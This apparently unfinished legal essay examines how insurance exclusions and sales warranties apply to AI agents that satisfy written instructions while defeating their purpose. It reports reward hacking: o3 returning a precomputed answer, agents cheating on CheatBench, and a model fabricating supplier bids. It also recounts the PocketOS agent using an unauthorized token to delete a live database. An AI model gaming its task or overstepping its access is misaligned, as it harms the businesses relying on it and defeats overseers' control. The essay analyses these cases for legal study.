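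The airline's policy expressly allowed basic economy passengers to change cabin. If the airline's purpose was to charge extra for flexibility, a customer's paid upgrade served that purpose, at least if the agent did not move the customer back down afterward. If its purpose was to prevent these customers from changing flights at all, the agent defeated that purpose.

Anthropic's system card treats the behavior as a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" but adds that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

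The grading changed the result too. Under the original answer key, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the airline tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the tasks and the grading, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed other errors at the same time, so the loopholes explain only part of the increase. Even so, a vendor that had warranted a score of 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 would have missed that score under the original key but met it under the corrected one. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for an earlier version of the airline test keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, leaving out some whose answer keys contradicted the airline's policy and others that were too vague.

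Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy said it was intended to prevent any path to a modification. But a clearer instruction does not always work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a fast program and instead returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated. Asked afterward whether this adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, telling the model to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect.

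Those ten answers resemble the knowledge the First Circuit described with "as Bowerman well knew", but they would be weaker evidence in court. Bowerman was the policyholder, so its knowledge was evidence of the purpose on which the exclusion depended. A model is not a party to the policy, and its answer cannot establish what the vendor intended. An adjuster could still use such an answer as modest evidence that a reader could infer the unwritten condition from the task.

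In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent AI agents tasks with planted opportunities to cheat. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. They deliberately left most expectations unwritten, reasoning that an interviewer does not have to list every forbidden kind of help. In their view, the same act can be proper or improper depending on how the user frames the task. An agent that looks up a published proof is doing its job if the user wants a proof, but cheating if the user is testing whether it can prove the result unaided.

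Some apparent cheating may be a fair reading of a loosely stated purpose. In another researcher's chess test, the prompt told agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which left it unclear whether they could use a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about demonstrating chess ability with other players, the cheating rate fell sharply.

### The fire-suppression system

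John Reilly, an English installer of fire protection systems, supplied carbon dioxide equipment for three printing presses. One of the presses caught fire in May 2004, the equipment failed, and the fire spread. The customer obtained a £2 million judgment against him. Reilly's insurance policy excluded claims over certain equipment that did not perform its intended function. The policy listed this equipment, without commas, as any "fire or intruder alarm switchgear control panel or machinery".

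In *Reilly v National Insurance and Guarantee Corporation Ltd* (2008), Reilly's lawyer argued that "fire or intruder alarm" described everything after it, so the exclusion covered only alarm systems and not the equipment Reilly had supplied for putting fires out. The insurer read the phrase as part of a list of separate items ending in machinery of any kind. The trial judge ruled for the insurer, but the Court of Appeal upheld only part of that ruling.

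The appeal judges preferred the insurer's reading of the list. If the drafter had meant only alarms, the words after "alarm" would have been unnecessary, and it would have been odd to name switchgear but omit sensors and wiring. Lord Justice Moore-Bick, who gave the main judgment, admitted that the insurer's reading did not make complete commercial sense either, since it was unclear why an insurer would single out these items.

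Reilly also argued that the clause was ambiguous, so the court should read it in his favor. Moore-Bick replied that "difficulty of construction is not the same thing as ambiguity". In his view, a court has to look for the true meaning first, and the policyholder benefits only if the clause is equally capable of two quite different meanings. Under the American Law Institute's rule, Reilly might have won with a reading that was merely reasonable. The difference matters for AI because deciding how generally to state a purpose is nearly always hard. In England, a vendor will not win just by showing that its agent's purpose could be stated at several levels of generality.

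The judges then had to decide whether the failed equipment was "machinery". The trial judge had treated the entire system as one piece of machinery. The Court of Appeal thought that was too large a unit and that a single pin was too small. It chose the valve on the main gas cylinder together with the device that opened it, and took their function to be releasing gas.

Nobody had yet established which part had failed, so the court gave an answer for each possibility. If the piston that opened the valve had not latched, machinery had failed and the exclusion applied. If the cylinder had been underfilled, the exclusion did not apply, because the cylinder was only a container and had released the gas it held. Nor did it apply if gas had leaked past the valve's seal. Moore-Bick recognized that a valve might have a second function, keeping gas in until it was needed, but he did not think the exclusion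 referred to that function. Reilly's cover for the £2 million could therefore depend on how narrowly the court described the valve's purpose.

This outcome is hard to reconcile with Moore-Bick's reasoning about alarms. He had said that distinguishing between the components of a failed alarm system made no commercial sense, because the insurer cares only whether the system worked. His answers on fire suppression require that distinction. The clause named alarms as complete systems but covered suppression equipment only through the word "machinery".

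### Model, agent or service

A policy on the failure of an "AI system" to perform its intended function will cause the same trouble if nobody specifies what the system includes. In the refund case, the system could be at least three things. It could be the model, whose function is roughly to follow instructions. It could be the agent, whose function is to resolve complaints and which combines the model with the vendor's software, the standing instructions and the connection to the payment system. Or it could be the service, which also includes the people around the agent, such as the manager who set its goal and anyone who should have been watching the refund totals.

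The choice also affects measured performance. In one of Anthropic's search tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% working alone and 87.0% when it directed a team of agents running on a smaller model. OpenRouter, which routes requests to the firms running AI models, cautions on its *τ²-Bench* page that its airline scores reflect both the model and the provider running it. The same model could therefore meet a warranted score in one product and miss it in another.

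Suppose the vendor's policy excludes the failure of any "AI model" to perform its intended function. If the model had misread the $200 limit and paid somebody $2,000, it would resemble the piston that did not latch, and the exclusion would apply. A model that followed a badly chosen instruction is more like the underfilled cylinder, which performed its own function with what somebody had put into it. On that comparison, the vendor would still be covered for the 3,000 refunds. If the policy instead *granted* cover for the failure of an AI model, the same comparison would mean that the refunds were not covered.

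An insurer could object that a cylinder cannot detect that it is underfilled, whereas a model may be able to detect that following an instruction would defeat the instruction's purpose. This objection is stronger if the developer advertised that ability. In a dispute between the vendor and the retailer, it seems most sensible to consider the purpose of the agent, because the vendor sold the agent. The purpose of the model is the better one to use for the developer's own policy.

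### Why nobody writes the whole purpose down

The comparison between AI goals and contracts goes back to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The paper starts from the reward function, which assigns a value to each action an AI system might take in each situation. Economists have a similar ideal, the complete contract, which specifies the consequences of every action in every possible state of the world.

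Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and some facts are too hard to prove in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, which leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. They argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, so badly specified goals are routine and largely unavoidable.

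They borrowed an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later has a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on moving boxes, the robot will ignore the vase and may knock it over. A person whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that an employer or a court would hold them responsible for breaking it. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this implied terms. The First Circuit similarly read a sound building into Bowerman's purpose.

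Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also discussed what happens when part of a job is easier to measure than the rest. A garage can count repairs more easily than it can check a diagnosis, but paying mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The refund agent's goal has the same weakness. Software can count open complaints, but somebody has to investigate a complaint to find out whether the customer deserves money. Economists have shown that it is sometimes better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, or leave it out.

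In 2018, the two authors thought that AI would need new tools to read a community's norms as people do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applied their comparison to language models and called its implications for those models underexplored. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well models infer what a contract leaves out. They hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, and asked laypeople, practicing lawyers and language models to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%.

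The models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. A current model can therefore probably infer that a retailer wants to pay only customers who are owed money, since most retailers do. It is more likely to be wrong about a retailer that has decided, for the sake of its reputation, to pay everyone who complains.

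A model that can infer a term may still not act on it, as o3's answers to METR show. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports a related problem among AI agents that negotiated and carried out contracts. The agents failed to include contingencies they could have expressed in ordinary language, and they broke their contracts when convenient.

The comparison with contracts fails on timing, because a court fills a gap afterward, when it knows what happened and has heard from both sides. The refund agent had to fill the gap before each payment, and it repeated its mistake 3,000 times before anyone could correct it. The person carrying boxes can ask the employer about the vase, and has a reason to ask because they might have to pay for it. An agent can ask only if someone has given it a way to, and it loses no money if it guesses wrong.

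Courts also have appeals to correct eccentric readings. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out that developers who train models on written principles have no comparable safeguard. In their example, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under science-fiction rules that forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. It responded to news of a virus lockdown by shutting a couple inside to keep them safe. In a test on 5,000 scenarios, rewriting ambiguous rules and prescribing a method for interpreting them each made models' judgments more consistent. Consistency would not have helped the retailer, because its agent could have consistently paid baseless complaints.

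Coverage depends on what people intended, so a court can read the missing condition into the agent's purpose even if no model would have inferred it. An adjuster therefore does not have to show that the agent could have inferred the condition. The agent's ability to do so matters more to whether the vendor or the developer was at fault.

### The refund agent at three levels

The table gives the agent's purpose at three levels of breadth and shows how each affects coverage under the vendor's policy. It assumes that the vendor owes the retailer damages, that the policy extends to financial loss, and that the insurer can prove any other condition of the exclusion.

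| Purpose | Did the agent fail? | If the policy excludes failures of purpose | If the policy covers failures of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce open complaints without paying more than $200 each | No | The vendor keeps its cover | The vendor has no cover |
| Settle complaints on their merits and refund only customers who are owed money | Yes, 3,000 times | The vendor loses its cover | The vendor has cover |
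| Help the retailer's business | Probably, depending on what the refunds brought in | The vendor loses its cover for almost any costly error | The vendor has cover for almost any costly error |

The narrowest statement of the purpose is the easiest to prove, because the manager wrote it down. But it has the same defect as Bowerman's argument, since the agent could also have satisfied it by deleting every complaint.

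The broadest statement has the defect the Ohio judges saw in "safety", and it makes failure hard to establish. If the average customer who received $100 went on to bring in more than $100 of extra profit, the agent helped the business. A purpose this broad can also excuse conduct that no retailer would accept. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids but reached a record average balance of $11,182, which counts as success if profit is the only measure.

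The middle statement is the best of the three. It includes a condition specific to refunds that any seller of complaint software would know about, without counting every loss as a failure. The parties could still argue about "merits", because many retailers pay some complaints they could reject, to keep customers happy. If this retailer's staff had usually paid one baseless complaint in ten as goodwill, the vendor could argue that the retailer would have wanted to pay 300 of the 3,000 refunds anyway, which would reduce the loss from $300,000 to $270,000.

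## Separate a system that failed from one that worked and did harm

Even if both sides agree on what the refund agent was for, coverage can depend on how it went wrong. Exclusion (k), the 1966 clause in the Cargill, Wild Rider and Bowerman cases, preserved coverage for "active malfunctioning", where a product does positive harm. Judges worked out what that meant largely from invented examples.

### Insecticide and hair tonic

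In the case of the sinking police-station floor, the First Circuit used insurance commentators' examples to distinguish passive failure from active malfunction. An insecticide that kills no insects or a hair tonic that doesn't prevent baldness has failed passively, so the exclusion applies. If the insecticide harms the crop or the tonic causes a scalp rash, the product has actively malfunctioned and its maker is still covered.

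Bowerman, the firm that recommended the cheaper floor, argued that any physical damage to someone else's property should count as active. The judges pointed out that a useless insecticide also leads to physical damage, because the insects eat the crop. They compared the floor's failure to keep the building intact to a hair tonic's failure to keep hair intact. They might have ruled for Bowerman if it had picked a cheap concrete substitute that gave off noxious vapors and made the basement unusable. Bowerman's opponent argued that a design error could never be an active malfunction. The judges rejected that too, because the exception depends on the kind of harm.

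One way to apply these examples is to ask what would have happened without the product. A farmer whose insecticide doesn't work loses the same crop as a farmer who used none, but a farmer whose insecticide kills the crop is worse off. The floor example fits this test less well, because without Bowerman's advice the city might have had the thicker slab.

By this test, the 3,000 refunds look like active harm. Without the agent, the complaints would have waited for a person and no money would have left the retailer's account. An insurer could call the same loss passive by comparing the people with baseless complaints to the insects and arguing that the agent failed to keep them away. That argument would be more convincing if the retailer had previously paid every complaint automatically and bought the agent to screen them.

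### A product that does its job

William Scarborough worked as a sandblaster on offshore drilling platforms until 1967 and later learned he had silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. He sued several companies, including Mississippi Valley Silica, which had supplied the sand. He alleged that the sand came without proper instructions. The supplier defeated the lawsuit and then tried to recover its legal costs from its insurers, which relied partly on exclusion (k).

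In *Scarborough v. Northern Assurance Company of America* (1983), the Fifth Circuit held that exclusion (k) applies only when a product fails to do what the policyholder intended. Nobody alleged that the sand had worked badly for sandblasting, so the exclusion did not apply to a claim that it had made a man ill.

When a policy's wording about purpose grants cover, as in the Philadelphia form, the same reasoning would leave the supplier without a claim, however much harm its sand had done.

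### Why insurers replaced the test

Insurers wanted manufacturers and contractors to bear the ordinary business risk of a product that doesn't work. PropertyCasualty360's *A Difficult Question to Answer* (2013) explains that a company controls the quality of its own work, and that insurance against poor quality would weaken its incentive to be careful. Exclusion (k) was meant to separate management's errors from employees' errors. According to a commentary that the First Circuit quoted, the exclusion denied cover to somebody who purposely chose a steel beam that was too weak. The judges added that a draftsman who miscopied a good specification would have cover.

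The earlier wording proved too difficult to understand, according to PropertyCasualty360, and a new exclusion replaced it in 1973. The new exclusion no longer mentioned intended purpose or active malfunctioning. It applied only to the loss of use of property that was not physically damaged. One part applied when a product did not meet the level of performance, quality, fitness or durability "warranted or represented by the named insured".

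That change made the maker's statements more important than its private aims. In the soy flour case, the judge called the comparison between Cargill's letter and a warranty irrelevant, but under the 1973 wording that comparison would have been a sensible argument. Under a similar clause for financial loss, the vendor's promise that its agent "resolves customer complaints" would matter more than its engineers' plans.

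The Insurance Services Office rewrote the exclusion again in 1986, after some courts read part of the 1973 version as applying only to breach of contract. The 1986 version refers to a "defect, deficiency, inadequacy or dangerous condition" in the product, or a failure to perform a contract. The word "intended" remains only in an exception for sudden physical injury to a product after it has been put to its "intended use".

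The revised exclusion still applies to products that don't work. In a 2002 case that PropertyCasualty360 describes, a water purification system did not perform as the contract required, and a fertilizer company had to shut down its operations. The court held that the exclusion left the supplier without cover because the system had caused no physical injury. An AI agent whose failure stopped a warehouse for a day would probably produce a similar dispute.

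### Departure from the design, or a bad design

Product-liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a weak spot in one bottle that the others don't have. In a design defect, every bottle matches the design, but the design makes them too weak. The Institute for Legal Reform (2011), an advocacy group of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, explains that the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, so a maker can be liable even if it was careful. Liability for design defects depends on fault, and claimants usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

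When a trained model produces harmful output that nobody designed, it isn't obvious whether the model failed or worked and did harm. Suppose the refund agent falsely tells a customer that the store gives refunds for five years. The developer trained the model to be truthful and nobody chose this answer, so the customer could call it a departure from the intended design. Training also resembles a factory process, because engineers set the conditions but don't control every result.

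But the restatement connects manufacturing defects with lapses in quality control, and inspecting copies of the model could not have caught this error because the copies are identical. The harm came from choices that affect every copy, such as the training data or the vendor's decision to let the model answer policy questions without looking up the policy. Most harmful outputs are therefore better described as the result of bad design than as departures from the design, a category that better fits slips such as an engineer typing a limit of $2,000 instead of $200.

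The more precisely a developer publicly describes how its model should behave, the easier it is to call any lapse a departure from the design, for which the developer would be liable without fault. Courts may hesitate to adopt a rule that gives developers a reason to publish less.

### Harm the policyholder expected

General liability policies usually also require that the damage be "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". An insurer might point to a log showing that the agent recorded "customer not owed" before paying the customer $100. If an employee had written that, the insurer would say the company knew. But the agent is software, not a person or company the policy insures, so its reasoning is not the insured's standpoint. The log matters if a person read it, or if the court also considers what the policyholder should have known.

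The harder question is whether a known error rate makes each error expected. A leading case concerns a sewage pump in Carter Lake, Iowa. In February 1975, the pump overloaded and shut off, and sewage flooded the basement of William and Kesano Mecseji. City workers reset the pump, but it failed the same way five more times that year, flooding the same basement. A jury awarded the couple $11,404.14.

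The city's insurer, Aetna, accepted that the policy covered the first flood but argued that it did not cover the others, because they were reasonably foreseeable and therefore expected. The Eighth Circuit rejected that test in *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna Casualty and Surety Company* (1979) because it would make the insurance almost worthless. The city would be liable only for foreseeable damage, which the policy would not cover. The court held instead that damage is expected when the policyholder knew or should have known that it was substantially probable.

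Aetna won on that test anyway. With hindsight, the judges put the chance of another flood on any particular day at about 2%, but they thought another was substantially probable at some point unless the city replaced the equipment or installed an alarm. At 2% a day, the chance of at least one more flood is about 45% within 30 days and 84% within 90. The later floods were therefore expected. Aetna still had to pay for the first four floods because it had taken over the city's defense without reserving its right to deny cover.

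The result depends on the period over which a court adds up the risk. An agent that wrongly refunds one complaint in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of getting the next one wrong, but a 99% chance of making at least one such mistake in 5,000 complaints. If the court uses the second figure, any business that uses an agent heavily counts as expecting the agent's errors and has no cover for them.

The best argument against that reading is that insurers routinely cover losses that are certain in aggregate. A delivery company with 1,000 vans knows that some will crash this year, but it can still buy liability cover because a predictable crash rate lets an insurer set a price. The Carter Lake judges were concerned with a narrower situation, in which the same pump failed in the same way and the city, knowing the cause, kept running it without fixing the problem.

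That suggests treating an agent's ordinary error rate as unexpected, and a repeated error as expected once somebody knows its cause and does nothing about it. Suppose the refund agent paid 600 baseless complaints each weekday, and the retailer's manager noticed the pattern on Tuesday evening but left the agent running. On this approach, the first $120,000 of refunds was unexpected and the remaining $180,000 was expected. This split is based on when the retailer found out, and the vendor's cover would depend on when the vendor did.

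Courts disagree about how much a policyholder has to know to lose cover. In a Washington case, a town built a sewage lagoon beside a couple's land after health officials warned that it might contaminate their well. It did, and the court refused cover because the town had taken a "calculated business risk". The Eighth Circuit thought decisions like this went too far. Courts applying New York law are more generous. They ask what the policyholder actually expected, and a calculated risk alone is not enough to refuse cover.

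Under the New York approach, AI vendors can gain an advantage by not testing their agents. A vendor that never tested its agent can truthfully say it expected no errors, while a vendor that measured them has written evidence of what it knew. The "should have known" test reduces this advantage, but insurers can then argue after any loss that better testing would have revealed the problem.

Safeguards can help a policyholder under either test. In a case that the Eighth Circuit cited, a cleaning solution damaged windows, and the court found an accident partly because the cleaners had applied water to protect the glass. In *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims*, Ryan, Vance and Boley (2025) consider chatbots accused of worsening users' delusions. They think the harm is neither expected nor intended for most providers, and similarly note that the best-known chatbots have extensive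 guardrails. They see more risk in products that maximize engagement among children or patients, especially where courts apply an objective test. They also warn that investigation may be difficult because providers will probably treat training information as confidential.

### When the deliberate act is the design

If a court focuses on the act that caused the harm, an insurer may not have to show that anyone expected that harm. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children. Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) reports that Meta argued its design choices were accidents for insurance purposes because it had not intended the resulting addiction or depression. More than 20 insurers said they had no duty to defend Meta, and a Delaware judge agreed with them in February 2026.

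Meta asked the judge to reconsider after a California jury found it negligent in one of the lawsuits. The judge refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), explaining that under California law a company can be negligent without there having been an "accident". The judge considered only the lawsuits' allegations of deliberate conduct and made no finding about what Meta intended. Meta appealed in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026).

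The reasoning worries companies that sell software, because almost everything a program does follows from somebody's deliberate choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) points out that general liability policies typically cover the kinds of damages claimed from Meta, and that insurers often write other policies to avoid overlapping with them. A company that loses its general liability cover may therefore have no other insurance for the claim. The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently about the sewage pump. It treated the first flood as an accident because the city had not intended it, even though the city's acts were intentional.

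Policyholders whose AI agents cause harm have an argument that Meta may not have. California courts can find an accident after a deliberate act if a further, unexpected event causes the damage. The vendor chose to build the refund agent and the manager chose its goal, but neither chose the refunds, so they could argue that the agent's decision to pay refunds on baseless complaints was the unexpected event. An insurer would answer that a business buys an agent to make decisions, and that one decision to pay a refund is not a separate event. The policyholder's argument seems stronger when the agent does something outside its task, as happened at a small software company in April 2026.

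### PocketOS and valid credentials

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing changes. According to the company's founder (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

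Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses this as its example of a loss with no intruder and "possibly no trigger". The data survived, although the article describes the backups as lost. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the company kept separate disaster backups, recovered the database and returned all the data. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane also said the data was restored. An insurance claim would therefore be mostly about the interruption. Crane spent a day helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

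The first-hand accounts also show that an agent can have "valid credentials" without permission to use them as it did. Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like any other. But nobody gave the agent the token for this job or asked it to delete anything. A policy that covers "unauthorized access" might pay if authority depends on what PocketOS permitted, but not if it depends on what the token technically allowed.

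The PocketOS deletion is a poor example of an agent acting as designed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands. The rule mentioned only git commands, which manage versions of code, so the deletion violated the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

Railway's system, by contrast, worked as designed, but the design was arguably bad. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in the dashboard, but deletions made through the programming interface were immediate. Railway has since given both the same delay, which suggests a safer alternative was available. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

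In August 2026, Reuters spoke to eight executives and to analysts about how insurers view such losses. Rooprai and Saini quote Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, as saying the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". QBE's head of cyber said cyber policies still cover the losses if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Most insurers were clarifying existing wording instead of adding exclusions, but some executives said targeted exclusions were under discussion. One concern was that an agent could make a costly decision while "acting as designed", which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event.

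That category fits the refund agent better than PocketOS. If a cyber insurer says the loss isn't a cyber event because the agent worked, and an errors and omissions insurer says there was no failure for the same reason, the business could be left without cover under either of the policies it bought for its technology.

### Four versions of the refund agent

The table classifies four ways the refund agent could go wrong. It assumes that the vendor owes the retailer damages, that each clause extends to financial loss, and that the agent's purpose is to settle complaints on their merits. The fourth column describes a clause like exclusion (k), including its exception for active malfunctioning.

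| What the agent does | Type of failure | Design | Exclusion like (k) | Cover for failure of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nobody | Passive | Depends on the cause | The vendor loses its cover if the cause was a design mistake | The vendor has cover |
| Invents a refund policy | Active | Probably a bad design | The vendor keeps its cover | The vendor has cover |
| Pays baseless complaints within the $200 limit | Active, if it is a failure at all | Follows a bad design | The vendor keeps its cover | The vendor has cover only if a court accepts this purpose |
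| Pays somebody $2,000 | Active | Departs from the written limit | The vendor keeps its cover | The vendor has cover |

Only the agent that overpays within its limit arguably did its job. Under exclusion (k), the vendor may not need to settle whether it did. If the agent served its purpose, the exclusion does not apply, as with the sand. If it failed by giving money away, the exception for active malfunctioning preserves the cover, though the vendor may have to prove that the exception applies. An AI exclusion that copied the words about purpose but left out the exception would remove the vendor's second argument.

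For the silent agent, the cause of the silence matters more than the purpose. If the vendor designed the agent to wait for a human approval that never came, the exclusion applies. If a technician installed the wrong version, the failure is more like the miscopied specification, and the vendor probably keeps its cover.

The $2,000 payment also gives the retailer its best claim under its own cyber policy, because the manager had expressly refused to authorize it. The insurer could reply, as an insurer might have in the PocketOS case, that the payment system accepted the agent's credentials. If the vendor's software was supposed to block payments above $200, its failure to do so would help the retailer show that the access was unauthorized.

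## Settle conflicts between the written specification and its purpose

The refund agent followed its written instructions and still gave away $300,000. An agent can also break its instructions while serving their purpose. If the retailer owes a customer $230 and the agent pays all of it despite a $200 limit, a court would award little for the breach, because the retailer lost only money it owed. It is more expensive when a system follows its specification but defeats the purpose, and judges in sales and construction cases have long had to decide who pays for that kind of failure.

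### Three warranties in American sales law

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute whose rules for sales of goods nearly every American state has adopted, with local changes. It gives a buyer up to three warranties, and the retailer would have to prove something different for each.

A seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact, making a promise, describing the goods or showing a sample, if this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. Under New York's version of this rule, printed in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), the seller doesn't have to use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty, but opinion and praise don't create one. The retailer can point to "resolves customer complaints" in the sales contract, but must then prove that paying off baseless complaints does not fit that description.

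The warranty of merchantability arises even if no one mentions it, provided the seller regularly deals in goods of that kind. The New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014) requires the goods, among other things, to be fit for their ordinary purposes and to pass without objection in the trade under the contract's description. The vendor would again argue that the trade calls a closed ticket "resolved". The retailer would argue that few complaints departments would accept software that pays nearly everyone who complains.

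Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-315* (2014), a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose requires that, when the contract was made, the seller had reason to know the buyer's purpose and that the buyer was relying on the seller's skill or judgment to supply something suitable. The vendor knew the retailer's purpose, but reliance is harder to prove if the retailer told the vendor exactly what to build.

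Sellers can remove the two implied warranties with a few words. Under the Code of Virginia's *Exclusion or modification of warranties* (1964), a disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability and, if written, be conspicuous. A disclaimer of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous. The words "as is" normally remove both warranties. A buyer that examined the goods as fully as it wanted before signing also has no implied warranty against defects it should have found. If the retailer tested the agent on old complaints for a month, the vendor could argue that the trial should have revealed the agent's generosity.

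An express warranty is harder to take back. According to the official comments in the D.C. Code (1963), a clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" cannot reduce the seller's obligation to supply what it described. If page 1 of the contract promises an agent that resolves complaints, the vendor therefore can't use such a clause on page 20 to withdraw that promise.

An entire-agreement clause is more useful to the vendor. It states that the signed document contains the whole deal, which makes it hard for the retailer to rely on earlier demonstrations and sales emails. It would not remove "resolves customer complaints", because those words are in the signed contract. It also does not remove the implied warranties by itself, because they come from the law rather than from the parties' earlier statements.

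All this assumes that an AI agent counts as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit held that software did, but in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court treated custom programming as a service. Lorin Brennan's *Why Article 2 Cannot Apply to Software Transactions* (2000), cited in Coale and Lynn's *Implied Warranties v. Express Specifications Under the Uniform Commercial Code* (2022), argues against applying Article 2 to software. The refund agent is harder to classify as goods than packaged software if the retailer pays monthly and reaches it over the internet. If a court called it a service, the retailer could probably rely on little beyond the contract's own promises and a duty of reasonable care.

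### Conforming to the documentation

Software sellers often try to replace the three warranties with one narrower promise, that the program will substantially conform to its documentation. In the English case *Kingsway Hall Hotel v Red Sky IT* (2010), a London hotel bought booking software from Red Sky under terms that promised the program would do, in all material respects, what its operating documents described, and that excluded other warranties. But the hotel had not received those documents before buying and had relied on Red Sky's advice. The judge held that the exclusion therefore did not apply and that the software had to be fit for the hotel's purpose. The hotel won because the software did not meet that standard.

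A promise like Red Sky's could be nearly worthless for an AI agent. If the documentation lists the agent's functions but does not explain when a refund is due, almost any refund conforms to it.

Acceptance tests can have a similar effect. Coale and Lynn describe a case in which a buyer of filter carbon wanted a particular grade, so long as it passed tests named in a military specification. The court saw no role for implied warranties. A retailer that agrees to accept any agent that handles 500 sample complaints correctly may likewise be entitled only to an agent that passes that test, even if it mishandles later complaints.

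### When the buyer writes the specification

Under a comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer's "precise and complete specifications" will often exclude the implied warranties, because a buyer who dictates the product is not relying on the seller. Coale and Lynn, two Texas lawyers who litigated the question, found that courts apply the comment in two ways.

Some courts ask whether the specification was complete. In a case about pumps for a smelting plant, the buyer's specification left the maker "no room for the exercise of its discretion", so the maker was not liable when the pumps wore out quickly. The Stardust Hotel in Las Vegas lost a claim over color variation in its carpet for a similar reason. Its decorator had chosen not to specify a more expensive yarn that would have prevented the variation, and the seller was not free to add the yarn and charge more.

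Other courts ask whether the specification *required* the defect. In one case, a chemical maker supplied an ingredient for tire rubber under a specification that accounted for 99.3% of the ingredient's contents. An impurity in the remaining 0.7% ruined the rubber. The maker had met the specification but still lost the case, because it could have kept the impurity out without violating the specification.

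Coale and Lynn prefer to ask whether the specification is complete, because a specification never requires what it leaves out, even when the buyer deliberately accepted a risk to get a lower price. Their point is fair for negotiated industrial goods, though it also tends to help sellers.

In the refund case, the retailer has a good case under either method. The manager wrote only one goal and one limit, which is far from complete, and left the agent to judge individual complaints. Businesses buy AI agents largely for that judgment, so a vendor will rarely be able to argue that its customer left no room for discretion. The instructions also didn't require the baseless refunds, because the agent could have reduced open complaints by investigating them and rejecting the bad ones. The vendor would have a much better case if the manager had written "refund every complaint under $200".

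### Spearin's sewer

Construction lawyers distinguish a design specification, which tells the contractor how to build something, from a performance specification, which states the result and leaves the method to the contractor. The leading U.S. case on design specifications is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918).

Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A six-foot sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans specified where to move it and what dimensions and materials to use. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the new section. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. A dam that neither side had known about, in a connecting sewer, forced water into the new section, which burst and flooded the excavation.

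Repairs would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the damage and either made the sewers safe or accepted the risk of more flooding. The government refused, and after 15 months of investigation and letters it canceled the contract.

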